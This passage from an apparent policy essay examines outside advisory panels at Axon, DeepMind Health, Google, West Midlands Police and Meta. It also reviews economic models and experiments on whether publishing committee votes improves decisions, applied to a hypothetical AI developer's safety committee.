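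Friedman told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Sentinel Colorado, that he wanted to see evidence that the technology had improved since his board judged it too unreliable. Smith said that the technology had become much more accurate and that the trial was early research rather than a product launch. Axon declined to name the company that supplied the face recognition model.

Critics could therefore hold Axon to the standard in the 2019 report six years later. But Friedman was now an outsider asking the company to release its test results, which he could have requested in a meeting when he was chair. The members who resigned had valued their "unparalleled view" of what Axon was thinking of building, and they gave that up when they left.

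### DeepMind Health's reviewers

In February 2016 DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had acquired in 2014, set up a health unit and a panel to scrutinise it. The unit's main product was Streams, an app that alerted doctors and nurses when blood tests suggested a sudden kidney injury. DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman personally chose the panel's nine reviewers.

On paper, DeepMind Health's Independent Review Panel had more freedom than any other company panel in this section. Its members signed no confidentiality agreements, could speak to the press whenever they wished, and were required only to publish an annual report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017). DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year to hire experts without its approval. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind covered the excess.

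The money paid for checks that the reviewers could not have made themselves. A security firm found eleven weaknesses in DeepMind's systems, ten minor and one of medium severity, and the panel published the firm's reports. A law firm examined how the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had given DeepMind identifiable records on 1.6 million patients to test Streams. It concluded that DeepMind had acted only on the hospital's behalf, so any breach of data protection law was the hospital's responsibility. In the same week as the panel's report, the British privacy regulator ruled that the Royal Free had broken that law.

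Because the reviewers could speak freely, they also revealed the limits of their knowledge. After a press briefing, Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* reported that the reviewers did not seem entirely sure how DeepMind applied AI to health data. Part of the confusion may have arisen because DeepMind's product, Streams, did not yet use AI.

In 2017 the panel advised DeepMind to adopt a firm policy of publishing all its future contracts with public bodies, with few or no redactions. A year later, DeepMind said that it had continued to suggest publication to its hospital partners and that its agreements with hospitals in Taunton and Yeovil were online. This practice fell short of the firm policy the panel had asked for, and it depended on who ran the unit.

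The reviewers anticipated that problem in their second report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018), where they asked what would happen if Alphabet, Google's parent company, told the unit to do something it had promised not to do. They recommended finding ways to make voluntary promises survive a change of leadership or a decision by the owner. King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, replied for the company that its contracts allowed it to use patient data only on hospitals' instructions. This reply addressed the use of data but not promises to publish contracts or keep an independent panel, which no hospital's instructions covered.

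Five months later, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the panel was "unlikely to be the right structure in the future" because Streams was becoming part of a global effort. Research Professional News reported that the move would end the panel. The transfer took about ten months. Afterwards, Medical Device Network found that Google had announced no plans to set up a similar panel or publish its contracts with the health service.

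The panel may also have had disagreements with DeepMind that it understated in its reports. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that members questioned their access to information, the power of their recommendations and DeepMind's independence from Google. The panel's 2018 report covers independence prominently, but the panel had publicly described its access as "almost unfettered" in 2017 and "broad" in 2018. Both accounts of access could be true if relations worsened later.

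The 2018 report also changed the terms of the panel's work. At the panel's suggestion, reviewers would receive £6,157 a year, because unpaid work was becoming hard to sustain. DeepMind would get at least five working days' notice before the reviewers published anything other than the annual report, and one of its executives would have the final say on new members. The notice period was a modest request for time to check facts. Control over appointments mattered more, because DeepMind would have less need to censor reviewers if it could choose them.

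### Google's council

Google's 2019 advisory council on AI ethics achieved little because it never met. Google announced the eight-member council in late March and planned to hold four meetings that year and publish a summary of the discussions. Employees and outside critics immediately objected to some members, particularly the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. One member, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, responded publicly that she knew "worse about one of the other people", according to IT Pro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*.

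Google closed the council little more than a week after announcing it, before it had reviewed any projects. The company said the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" (Axios, *Google ends controversial AI advisory board*, 2019). The disagreement that became public was about who should advise Google, not about anything Google was building.

The public had only a list of names to react to, so publicity may not be to blame for this. Critics might have objected to the same people even if the council had already produced useful advice, but Google would at least have had that advice to defend.

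### The West Midlands committee

The West Midlands committee began in 2019 as a panel of unpaid outsiders advising England's second-largest police force and the elected commissioner who oversaw it. It examines tools from the force's data laboratory, often while they are still proposals, but the police do not have to follow its advice. The commissioner's office publishes the committee's minutes and many of its papers.

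Its best-known case concerned software intended to predict who would commit their first serious offence with a gun or knife within the next two years. The Home Office funded the work, and West Midlands Police led it for several forces. Developers had estimated that the system could be up to 75% accurate. In 2020 they told the committee that they had found a coding error, and that once it was corrected, the system's predictions for the West Midlands were right less than a fifth of the time. The committee unanimously refused to support further work on the system in its existing form. WIRED used the published papers to report the failure that August, and the police stopped developing the system, which they had never used in their work.

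This is the clearest example here of a committee's paperwork informing the public about a failed AI tool. It is weaker evidence that the committee changed the outcome, because the developers had found the error themselves and might have abandoned the software anyway. Publication certainly prevented the project from ending without public notice, and other police forces considering similar software could read why this one had failed.

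The committee's first chair, the legal scholar Marion Oswald, assessed the model in a 2022 article. She argued that a committee like this needs the support of law and guidance written for policing, scientific and ethical standards, and accountability at every level of the force. As chair, she had access that few academics have, but she was evaluating something she had helped to run. A comparison with a force that built similar tools without a committee would give better evidence of the committee's influence.

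The committee has outlasted the panels at Axon and DeepMind. It probably helped that the committee sits under an elected police and crime commissioner, because the force could not close it by reorganising. In November 2025 the British government announced that it would abolish police and crime commissioners in 2028, so another public body will need to take responsibility for the committee.

### Meta's Oversight Board

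Meta's Oversight Board is the only panel here with binding power, which is limited to deciding whether individual posts stay on Facebook, Instagram or Threads. Meta must comply with these rulings unless doing so would break the law. The board's recommendations on wider policy are advisory, but Meta must respond to them publicly within sixty days. Meta funded the board in advance through a trust, so it cannot immediately stop paying the board after an unwelcome decision.

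In February 2024, Meta's Oversight Board upheld the company's decision to leave up a video of Joe Biden that had been edited to make it look as if he was touching his adult granddaughter inappropriately. Meta had left it up because its rule on manipulated media covered only videos that used AI and made people appear to say things they had not said. The board called the rule incoherent and recommended labelling misleading videos instead of removing them merely because they were fake. In April, Meta announced that it would label a much wider range of AI-generated content. The board's optional advice had more effect than its binding decision, which left the video up, because the advice helped to change how Meta treated AI content across its platforms.

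The board publishes disagreement without naming anyone. In April 2025, a majority upheld Meta's decision to leave up two videos about transgender people in the United States, and the published decision included a minority's argument for removing them. Readers could weigh both arguments but couldn't tell who had made them or how many members were in the minority. Anonymity protects members from harassment, which was Debian's reason for hiding names, but it also prevents anyone from checking whether a member is consistent across cases.

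Meta's overall record of following the board's advice looks good, but the totals combine finished work with promises. By the spring of 2023 the board had made 191 recommendations, and by its own count Meta had carried out, partly carried out or reported progress on about two-thirds. By late 2025 the number had passed 300 and the share was roughly three-quarters. The totals also count translating Facebook's rules into Punjabi, which Meta did, the same as recommendations that might lose it users or money. The board's more detailed tracking is more useful because it separates changes that published information confirms from those that Meta merely claims to have made.

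The board's standing also did not ensure that Meta would consult it on the biggest decisions. In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and not publishing an assessment of their effects on human rights. Meta's conduct resembled Axon's in 2022, except that the Oversight Board's members stayed and continued to publish decisions.

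### Whether publicity replaced power

Publicity helped most when the company had something specific to lose and could easily change course. Axon could pause work on a drone it had not yet built, and DeepMind could put a hospital contract online at almost no cost. But neither panel could make the change last, and Axon could return to face recognition after the people who had advised against it were gone. Schuett and colleagues note that an ethics board usually can't force a company's directors to act, and publishing did not give any of these panels that power.

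Freedom to speak did not protect panels from closure either. DeepMind's reviewers had the most freedom, but they lost their role in a corporate reorganisation. The two panels that lasted had support that their hosts could not easily withdraw, from a public office in the West Midlands and a funded trust at Meta. With so few panels, this may be a coincidence. Organisations that intend to listen to their advisers may also be more willing to give them secure support.

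A duty to reply is a useful compromise between advice that a company can ignore and a veto that it would probably refuse to grant. Under its sixty-day deadline, Meta has to answer publicly even when it rejects the advice. Under a similar duty, Axon would have had to explain its rejection of the 8–4 vote before announcing a larger version of the same idea. American drug advisory committees rely on much the same pressure, since they vote in public but the regulator can overrule them.

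These panels also had roughly the opposite powers to the safety committees on AI developers' boards. OpenAI's committee can delay a model but doesn't publish its reasons. Axon's advisers had no power to delay the drone, though they eventually published their reasons. An AI developer that wanted outsiders to trust its safety committee could keep the committee's power to delay a release and also let it publish its conclusions without asking first, as DeepMind let its reviewers do.

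## Arguments and models: how publicity changes what committee members say

A safety committee that published its conclusions would help outsiders only if its members still voted for what they thought right. People have argued for more than two centuries about whether publicity makes members more or less likely to do so, and economists have more recently modelled the question mathematically. Most of these models assume that members have *career concerns*, meaning that they want to appear able or loyal to those who decide on future posts.

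### The case for an audience

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham made the classic case for publicity in his *Essay on Political Tactics*, written around the time of the French Revolution. He thought that anyone with power is constantly tempted to misuse it, and that public attention is the steadiest check. He allowed exceptions, for example where openness would help an enemy or needlessly hurt an innocent person. An AI developer could use the first to withhold a description of a model's weak points and the second to withhold the name of a junior engineer who made a mistake, but neither would normally cover the directors' votes.

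The political theorist Jon Elster has argued that an audience changes the reasons people give, whatever their motives. A director who owns shares can't tell the public that a model should be released because the shares will rise. He has to offer a reason that people without shares could accept, and he may then find it awkward to drop that reason when it counts against him. Elster called this the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". This force is weak when a respectable reason is always available, and a director who wants a release for the money can usually say that customers need the product.

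Accountability matters most in organisations whose decisions affect people with no say in them. Stockholders who dislike a decision can sue or sell, and voters can remove a government, but the people a dangerous model might harm often have none of these options. Published votes and reasons would at least give them evidence to take to an attorney general, a legislature or a newspaper. Outsiders need that evidence to ask the right questions, although the experience of Axon's advisers showed that evidence alone gives people little power.

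Economic theory once seemed to support almost any increase in openness. Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that when the problem is to get someone to work hard, extra information about that person never hurts the employer, as Prat recounts in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005). *Information acquisition and transparency in committees* (2012) finds something similar for groups. Committee members in its model can make an effort to inform themselves. They make more effort under transparency (the discipline effect), so correct decisions become more likely. On the imaginary safety committee, Eng would probably have insisted on getting the test results earlier if he had known the public would read how he voted.

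### The case against

A member who works hard may still hide what she finds. *Decision–making procedures for committees of careerist experts* (Levy, 2007) summarises the critics' complaint that decision-makers conceal their private views in public, so the group loses information it needed. The US Supreme Court made the same point in its 1974 Watergate ruling, although it ordered President Nixon to hand over his tapes. In a passage Prat quotes, the Court said that people who expect an audience "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances".

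When their words are public, members may posture, making speeches for outside supporters instead of trying to persuade their colleagues. They may also conform to what outsiders expect from an able or loyal member. Compromise becomes harder because giving ground in public can look like defeat. The delegates who drafted the US Constitution in 1787 met in secret. George Mason, a delegate, called the secrecy "a proper precaution" against misunderstandings of unfinished work, and James Madison later said that it had let delegates change their minds.

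All of this is plausible, and so are Bentham's and Elster's arguments. The models are useful because they specify when one effect outweighs the other.

### Seeing a vote without seeing its result

Prat's main distinction is between outsiders learning what an expert did and learning how it turned out. In his model an expert receives private evidence and chooses between two options. The expert doesn't know how able he is, and cares only about how able others think he is.

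To illustrate the difference, suppose a safety committee reviews new models, one in four of which is dangerous. Half of the possible committee members are able and read the evidence correctly 95% of the time, while the other half are ordinary and read it correctly 60% of the time. Nobody, including the members, knows who is which. Each member examines the evidence alone and votes "hold" or "release". Assume for now that they vote honestly and that outsiders see the votes but never learn whether the model was dangerous.

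| How a "hold" vote comes about | Able member | Ordinary member |
|---|---|---|
| The model is dangerous and the member sees it | 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.2375 | 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15 |
| The model is safe and the member gives a false alarm | 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0375 | 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30 |
| Total chance of voting "hold" | 0.275 | 0.45 |

Bayes' rule gives the chance that someone who voted "hold" is able. Since the two kinds of member are equally common, that chance is 0.275 ÷ (0.275 + 0.45), or 0.38. An able member votes "release" with probability 0.725 and an ordinary one with probability 0.55, so the chance that someone who voted "release" is able is 0.725 ÷ (0.725 + 0.55), or 0.57. It is reasonable for outsiders to think less of a member who votes "hold", because most models are safe and ordinary members give twice as many false alarms as correct warnings.

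Now suppose Dutta's evidence points to danger. If she votes "hold", outsiders put the probability that she is able at 0.38, and if she votes "release", they put it at 0.57. A member who cared only about her reputation would vote to release. The other members and the public can work this out, so the votes stop carrying information. If all five members settle on "release", the committee stops no dangerous models, whereas five honest members deciding by majority would have stopped 92% of them.

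The calculation changes if the truth later emerges. A correct vote then leaves a belief of 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60), or 0.613, and a wrong vote leaves 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.40), or 0.111. Dutta also has to ask how likely it is that her evidence is right. The average member reads the evidence correctly 77.5% of the time, so the chance that the model is dangerous, given that her evidence says so, is

(0.25 × 0.775) ÷ (0.25 × 0.775 + 0.75 × 0.225) = 0.534.

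She now does better by voting honestly, which means voting "hold". That vote gives her an expected belief of 0.534 × 0.613 + 0.466 × 0.111, or 0.38, compared with 0.466 × 0.613 + 0.534 × 0.111, or 0.34, if she votes "release".

The advantage of voting honestly is small, though. Dutta would prefer an honest vote only if the truth emerged in at least about 85% of cases. Dangerous models would also have to be fairly common. If fewer than 22.5% of models were dangerous, a warning would be wrong more often than right, and a member who wanted to look able would ignore it. If one model in ten were dangerous, Dutta would expect 0.25 from "hold" and 0.47 from "release", even though her evidence had raised the chance of danger from 10% to 28%. She would therefore vote for release, while most people would want the committee to hold a model with a 28% chance of causing a disaster.

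### Why seeing more can be worse

In that example, outsiders who know the outcome lose nothing by also seeing the vote, because members are as good at recognising dangerous models as safe ones. In Prat's own example, by contrast, the two possible states are equally likely, but an able expert always recognises one of them and has to guess when the other holds. An ordinary expert always guesses.

When the employer sees which option an expert chose, the option that able experts recognise is the safer choice for the expert's reputation. If it turns out to be right, the employer's belief that the expert is able rises to two-thirds, while an expert who chose the other option must be ordinary. If it turns out to be wrong, the belief stays at one-half whichever option the expert chose. So every expert chooses that option and is right half the time. If the employer saw only success or failure, the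 expert would follow the evidence and be right five times in eight.

Conformity therefore need not favour release, because its direction depends on which vote looks clever to outsiders. If people judge safety experts by their ability to spot dangers that others miss, public votes would push members to hold back too many models.

Prat also shows that the better outsiders can observe results, the more safely they can observe decisions. He notes that more than thirty countries with open government codes allow some secrecy while officials are still deciding, and that Sweden gives citizens no right to information about a decision until it takes effect. A safety committee could apply the same idea by publishing its votes some months after a release, when users have had time to find problems. The delay would help only if the people who judge the members waited for those results before judging them.

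A promise to keep votes private is also hard to believe. Once a decision is over, the employer always gains from learning who chose what, and Prat finds that the temptation to find out is strongest when secrecy was most useful. Members of an AI developer's board have another reason to doubt such a promise, because a court can order disclosure despite it.

### When outsiders see only the committee's decision

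Prat studied a single expert. A committee can hide behind its collective decision, but members who do so still have reputations to protect.

Levy (2007), in *Decision making in committees*, finds that when individual votes are secret, members tend to vote for the outcome the voting rule already favours. If a reform needs a supermajority, they vote against it more often, which makes a cautious rule more cautious. Publishing individual votes removes this effect. In the safety committee, secret voters would hold releases too often if four of five members had to agree to a release, and would let too many through if four of five had to agree to stop one.

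Levy nonetheless finds that secrecy combined with the right voting rule can produce better decisions than openness. *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees* (Mattozzi and Nakaguma, 2022) gives one reason in its summary of her work. In Levy's model, members know how able they are, and when votes are public, the able ones vote against the expected option too often in order to set themselves apart. In Prat's model, the expert doesn't know his own ability, so he can't use a daring vote to signal confidence in it. Publishing votes could therefore lead to too little dissent or too much, depending on how well members know their own competence.

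In *On Committees of Experts*, Visser and Swank (2005) let the members talk before they vote. In their basic model, which they published in final form in 2007, two members consider a project that looks bad in advance. An able member sees the project's true value and an ordinary one guesses, but neither knows which kind he is. Outsiders never learn whether the decision was right.

Disagreement is embarrassing in this model because two able members would always see the same thing. Suppose half of all members are able. Then both members are able in a quarter of pairs, and these pairs always agree, while the other pairs agree half the time. By Bayes' rule, outsiders who learn that two members agreed put each one's chance of being able at 0.60, compared with 0.33 if they learn that the two disagreed. The member who was right loses as much as the one who was wrong, so both want to claim afterwards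 that they had agreed all along, which Visser and Swank call a united front.

Members would have the same reason to hide differences in their votes, so requiring named votes might produce a run of unanimous decisions from which outsiders would learn nothing. Apache's directors had a similar convention of presenting a united position after a vote.

The decision also affects how able the members seem. If the project goes ahead only when both members like it, approval shows that they agreed, while rejection may mean that they didn't. If half of all members are able, approval raises the estimated probability that each member is able from 0.50 to 0.60, and rejection lowers it to 0.45. Members who care enough about their reputations will therefore sometimes approve the project when their evidence conflicts. Levy found the opposite, that secret voters lean towards the option that needs less agreement.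 In her model the members know their own abilities and don't discuss the evidence, so the case for secrecy depends partly on whether members discuss the evidence before they vote.

Members can also mislead one another in private. Visser and Swank find that the member who cares most about his reputation has the strongest incentive to exaggerate the project's benefits. They compare this with the Kennedy administration's discussions of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, in which CIA officials gave too optimistic an account of their own plan. The historian Arthur Schlesinger hesitated to object because he feared others would think him presumptuous.

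Swank and Visser (2018), in *Committees as Active Audiences*, distinguish between a member's reputation with colleagues, who judge the discussion, and with outsiders, who judge the group's decision. Holding a safety committee's meetings in private removes only the outside audience, so a member who wants to impress the chief executive has as much reason to keep quiet as before.

### Why a public change of mind is costly

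*How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2016; journal version 2018) describes how publicity makes committee members stick to positions they no longer believe. It compares three arrangements. Under secrecy, outsiders see only the decision. Under *mild transparency* they also see how each member voted, and under full transparency they see the discussion as well. In all three, the truth comes out after the decision.

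Changing the status quo requires two members to agree. Able members know the right answer, ordinary ones have weaker evidence, and each member knows which kind he is. Members take a straw poll, say how confident they are, and then vote.

In private, everyone tells the truth. An ordinary member admits that he is unsure, defers to an able colleague, and shares the credit for a correct decision. In public, admitting that he is unsure would damage his reputation. Switching sides between the straw poll and the vote would also reveal that he is ordinary, because an able member would never need to switch. He therefore votes as he first spoke, even when his colleague has convinced him that he is wrong.

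The effect on mistakes depends on which decision needs agreement. Suppose half the members are able, the ordinary ones are right 60% of the time, and dangerous and safe models are equally common. Fehrler and Hughes's formulas then give these error rates.

| Mistake | Everything private | Everything public, both must agree to release | Everything public, both must agree to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
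| Releasing a dangerous model | 10% | 4% | 36% |
| Holding a safe model | 10% | 36% | 4% |

Publicity raises the average error rate from 10% to 20%. But if the company releases a model only when both members agree, publicity also more than halves the number of dangerous releases. Someone who feared dangerous releases far more than delays could reasonably prefer the public committee, even though its members use their information badly. The same publicity would do serious harm in a company that releases a model unless both members object.

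The theory predicts that mild transparency, meaning named votes published without a transcript, does no harm, because members can still confide in each other before they vote. That would make it an attractive compromise, but in Fehrler and Hughes's laboratory experiment, groups under mild transparency made nearly as many mistakes as groups whose discussions were also public.

### Members with a stake in the answer

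In the models so far, committee members want only to look competent or to make a good decision. Real directors may also own shares, work for a customer or have a long-standing view about AI risk.

Mattozzi and Nakaguma add such biases and compare named votes with a published tally. In their model, some members know the right answer and the others know that they don't. Publishing names discourages an informed member from voting for her own interest, because outsiders will see that she got it wrong. An uninformed member would often do best to abstain and let informed colleagues decide, but an abstention next to his name looks like incompetence, so he votes anyway, possibly for the option that suits him. Mattozzi and Nakaguma conclude that named votes work better when biases are large, and a tally when they are small. On this reasoning, the case for naming is stronger for a committee of major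 shareholders than for one of independent scientists.

Organisations can also disclose committee members' biases. In *Anonymous Accountability*, Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026) ask whether organisations should name the members who have conflicts of interest or publish only how many members lean each way.

In the model, experts file sealed yes-or-no reports under their own names. Each expert leans one way, perhaps because of a financial tie, and is personally worse off for reporting against that lean. An auditor knows every expert's lean and commits in advance to one of three policies: hide the leans, name them, or publish the count. The auditor releases any information only after the reports are in. Outsiders then learn the truth and update their beliefs about each expert's ability.

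The count of experts leaning each way is as informative as their names for judging the question itself. Suppose Ames reports "release", Brandt reports "hold", and the auditor announces that one of them leans each way. Either both reported what suited them, if Ames is the one who leans towards release, or both reported against their interests, if Brandt is. In both cases the two reports are equally strong and cancel out, so a reader who wants to know whether the model is safe doesn't need to know who had which conflict. Lukyanov and Salakhov prove this for panels of any size, provided that experts are equally honest under both policies.

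But experts are less honest when their conflicts of interest are disclosed, because disclosure gives them an excuse. If outsiders know that Ames has shares in the company, they discount his vote for release, but they also stop treating it as a sign of poor judgement, since an able shareholder might have voted the same way. Voting in his own interest therefore damages his reputation less than it would if outsiders didn't know about the shares.

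Lukyanov and Salakhov measure this by the reputation an expert can expect to gain from following evidence against her own lean. The calculation here uses the able and ordinary members of the worked example, but assumes that dangerous and safe models are equally common. If experts follow their evidence in one out of ten cases where it conflicts with their lean, the formulas give an expected gain of 0.019 when conflicts are hidden and 0.005 when they are named. The gap disappears if everyone always follows the evidence, because outsiders then have no reason to care who leans which way.

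The ratio 1:4:5 describes the opposite extreme, where almost nobody reports against their interest. The gain is then close to zero under every policy, but it grows at different speeds as experts become more honest. In a very large panel, it grows four times as fast when the auditor hides the conflicts as when the auditor names them, and five times as fast when the auditor publishes the count. The ratio does not depend on the experts' abilities.

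The count does better than secrecy because outsiders can compare the reports with it. If they know that ten of twenty experts lean towards release but only nine voted for it, they can infer that at least one expert voted against his interest. They can't tell which one, so they have to reconsider everyone who voted "hold", and no individual can use a published conflict as an excuse for voting "release".

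This comparison is weak in a small panel. Lukyanov and Salakhov's formula gives the following values on the same scale, where naming conflicts is always 1 and hiding them is always 4.

| Experts on the panel | Publishing the count |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 4.8 |

With one expert, publishing the count of conflicts is the same as naming that person's conflict. With five, publishing the count gives a much stronger incentive than naming conflicts but a weaker one than hiding them. With ten, it gives a slightly stronger incentive than hiding them. A committee of five might still prefer to publish the count, because hiding conflicts also deprives the public of information it needs to interpret the votes.

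Lukyanov and Salakhov also identify conditions under which experts report some of their evidence if the auditor publishes the count, but none of it under the other two policies. The panel must have at least ten experts, and their average accuracy must be below about 72%. The members in the worked example average 77.5%, so the result would not cover them even on a large panel. Where the result applies, publishing the count makes honest reporting possible but doesn't ensure it, because an outcome in which everyone follows their own interest can still persist.

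The proof assumes an idealised panel. The experts don't know their own ability, don't discuss the case, and don't learn the count before they report. Each is equally likely to lean either way, independently of the others, and outsiders can't work out the leans from public information. Lukyanov and Salakhov don't claim that any institution already uses their scheme.

### Which assumptions fit an AI safety committee

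The assumption that members don't know their own ability is reasonable for AI safety, because committees have judged few advanced models and have had little chance to learn which of their warnings were right. But members know how well they have prepared. Eng knew that he hadn't finished reading the test results, so he is closer to the ordinary member in Fehrler and Hughes's model, who knows that he is unsure and doesn't want to say so in public.

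It is less clear whose opinion the members care about. In most of the models, the people who benefit from good decisions also judge the members. On an AI developer's committee, other directors, trustees or stockholders can reappoint a director, but much of the danger falls on people outside those groups. If those making appointments want fast releases, a member could lose her seat over a named vote to hold one back. A professor or a chief executive from another industry has less to fear, because most of her career lies elsewhere.

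The truth about a model also emerges unevenly. Users may discover that a released model is dangerous, but nobody may ever find out whether the company was right to hold one back. In the worked example, the risk of exposure after a release would still be enough to keep Dutta honest if her vote decided the matter, because "hold" would leave her with an expected 0.38 whether or not the truth emerged. The larger difficulty is that a dangerous model may do no visible harm for years. Lukyanov and Salakhov find that if the truth never emerges, naming or hiding conflicts gives experts no initial incentive to go against their interests, while the count still gives some. For a panel of five, that incentive would be about 1.5 on the scale above.

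The worked example assumes that a false alarm and a missed danger do the same damage to a member's reputation. This assumption fits AI organisations badly, because a needless delay may cost a company some revenue, while a missed danger may kill people. Outsiders who want cautious members would have to forgive false alarms, which is easier if they can read how strong the evidence looked at the time.

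Visser and Swank's assumption that able people always agree fits even worse. Dutta and an equally able colleague could read the same test results and vote differently because Dutta was willing to take a greater risk. If the public saw only a split vote, it might conclude that one of them was incompetent. Publishing a short reason from each could prevent that mistake.

A committee could fairly easily adopt one feature of Lukyanov and Salakhov's design and have members file written assessments before they meet. Members then could not copy a colleague or the chief executive, and the later discussion could still correct mistakes. Keeping members' conflicts of interest anonymous would be much harder. Anthropic's safety and risk committee had two members when the company filed to go public, so reporting that two members leaned the same way would identify both. Directors' jobs are also usually public,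 so outsiders could often work out their conflicts.

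## Experiments on open committees and public trust

The models predict that committee members will adjust their words and votes to protect their reputations, but the models assume that people calculate more carefully than most directors do. Researchers can test this prediction in an experiment by randomly assigning some people an audience and others none, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the audience. Other experiments measure what readers think of a public body after they see its minutes.

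### Two voters and a jar of balls

In May 2013, 132 students in Zurich played a committee game for money. Fehrler and Hughes put them in groups of three, each with two voters and an observer, and reshuffled the groups for each of twenty rounds. A coin toss selected a blue jar or a red one, and the voters had to work out which. Blue was the default, so the group chose red only if both voters voted for it.

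Each voter had a one-in-four chance of being an expert who knew the colour for certain. Everyone else saw one ball from the jar, whose colour matched the jar's only 55% of the time. The voters told each other what they had seen, chatted on screen for 90 seconds and voted. The observer then learned the true colour and estimated how likely each voter was to be an expert. Voters earned more when this estimate was higher, but nothing extra for a correct group decision.

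| What observers saw | Groups wrong when the jar was blue | Groups wrong when the jar was red | Groups wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision only | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| The decision and each person's vote | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| The decision, the votes and the discussion | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

As the theory predicted, openness made groups stick with the default. If blue stands for holding a model back and red for releasing it, the open committees made far fewer wrongful releases but nearly twice as many needless delays. The gaps between the top and bottom rows for each colour are too large to be due to chance. The overall rise from 27% to 33% is less certain because it is small relative to the margin of error.

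The middle row contradicts the theory, which predicted that publishing votes alone would do no harm. Of the experts whose votes were visible, 19% lied to their partners about the colour, while none did when observers saw only the decision. A correct vote is better proof of expertise if ordinary voters can't copy it, so experts had a reason to mislead their partners. They also risked nothing by doing so, because observers graded each voter on his own vote and largely ignored the group's result.

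This is a problem for named votes. On the imaginary safety committee, Dutta might save her best evidence for her published dissent instead of using it to persuade Costa. Outsiders could discourage this by judging members partly on the whole committee's decisions, but that would bring back some of the pressure to appear united.

When observers could also read the discussion, voters became reluctant to admit ignorance. Only half mentioned how well informed they were. Four-fifths of that half claimed to be experts, and about half of these claims were false. When the discussion was private, more than 90% told their partners how much they knew, and almost nobody lied.

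Openness also made ordinary voters less likely to give way when a partner with the opposite evidence claimed to be an expert. They always changed sides in private, but fewer than half did in public. Changing sides in public cost them only about 0.65 Swiss francs on average, much less than the theory had predicted.

The game could not detect the discipline effect, the main benefit that supporters of publicity expect, because voters were given their evidence and so could not prepare better when watched. They also had no reason to care about the jar, while a director may care a great deal about whether a model is safe. The experiment is good evidence that an audience makes people hide their ignorance, but it can't show whether that harm outweighs the gain from better preparation.

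### Web pages for Vietnamese legislators

In *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012) tested how publicity affects politicians who could lose their careers. Delegates to the National Assembly of Vietnam, a one-party state, can question government ministers for two days near the end of each session, but about 70% of delegates ask nothing.

Working with the online newspaper VietnamNet, the researchers created web pages for 144 randomly chosen delegates and compared these delegates with 318 others. The pages first introduced the delegates, and drew 1.3 million page views before the mid-2010 session began. During the session, a scorecard on each page counted the delegate's speeches and questions, showed how many questions criticised the government, and compared the delegate with colleagues. VietnamNet updated the scorecard daily and told each of the 144 delegates about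 it by letter.

The assembly already published transcripts of these sessions, but as Word files of 200 pages or more. The researchers and several assistants took over a month to count what individual delegates had said. The experiment therefore tested the effect of making a public record easy to use. An AI developer that posted its minutes as long, unsearchable files might see little of the harm or benefit of openness until a journalist built a scorecard from them.

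On average, the pages had no detectable effect on how many questions delegates asked or how critical those questions were. Malesky and colleagues then looked at how common internet access was in each delegate's province, since delegates in well-connected provinces would expect more of their neighbours to read the pages. Their estimates imply the following changes.

| Internet subscriptions per 100 residents | Estimated effect of a page on questions asked |
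|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 more |
| 1.5 | None |
| 8 | 1.2 fewer |

Only Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City had about eight subscriptions per 100 residents. Among delegates with pages there, the share of critical questions also fell by about 12 percentage points relative to delegates without pages. But they gave more speeches in debates on draft laws, about 0.6 more each by the same kind of estimate, and those speeches rarely embarrass anyone powerful. An AI safety committee could respond to publicity similarly, by commenting at length on a model's documentation while asking fewer questions about whether to release it.

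In *Sunshine works* (2013), James Anderson of the World Bank interprets the same results as favourable to openness. He points out that more than 80% of delegates worked in settings where the estimates predict a positive effect, though not a statistically significant one. He also objects that the two groups differed before the experiment started. For example, the delegates who received pages had won their seats with slightly smaller shares of the vote.

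Both readings fit the table but emphasise different rows. The experiment randomised which delegates received a page but not which provinces had good internet access, so something else about the two big cities could explain the bottom row. Malesky and colleagues controlled for wealth, population and several other differences, but still call this part of their work more speculative. The absence of an average effect is the more reliable finding, but the bottom row is more relevant to a leading AI developer, because journalists and rivals would read its directors' votes within hours.

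The pages may also have damaged careers. Before the 2011 election, delegates who had them were 9.5 percentage points less likely to win renomination, although this estimate is statistically significant only by the loosest of the usual tests. Malesky and colleagues found no sign that voters had reacted to the pages, so the effect more likely came from the officials who control nominations. *Testing Legislator Responsiveness to Citizens and Firms in Single-Party Regimes* (Malesky, Todd and colleagues, 2019) reports a later trial in the assembly. That trial told delegates what citizens and firms thought instead of telling the public about delegates, so it was not a replication.

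Scorecards appeared to have the opposite effect in Uganda, where elections are more competitive. Malesky and colleagues cite a pilot study by Macartan Humphreys and Jeremy Weinstein in which legislators with published scorecards were 50% more likely to take part in later sessions. The comparison is loose because the countries differ in many ways, but it supports the idea that the effect of publicity depends on who decides whether legislators keep their seats. Directors of AI companies are closer to Vietnamese delegates in this respect, because the public can't re-elect them.

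### When having to explain a judgment improves it

Psychologists have mostly studied a milder kind of publicity. Researchers tell some participants to expect to justify a judgment to somebody, and compare their answers with those of people who won't have to. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this research and found that accountability sometimes reduced bias, sometimes increased it and sometimes had no effect.

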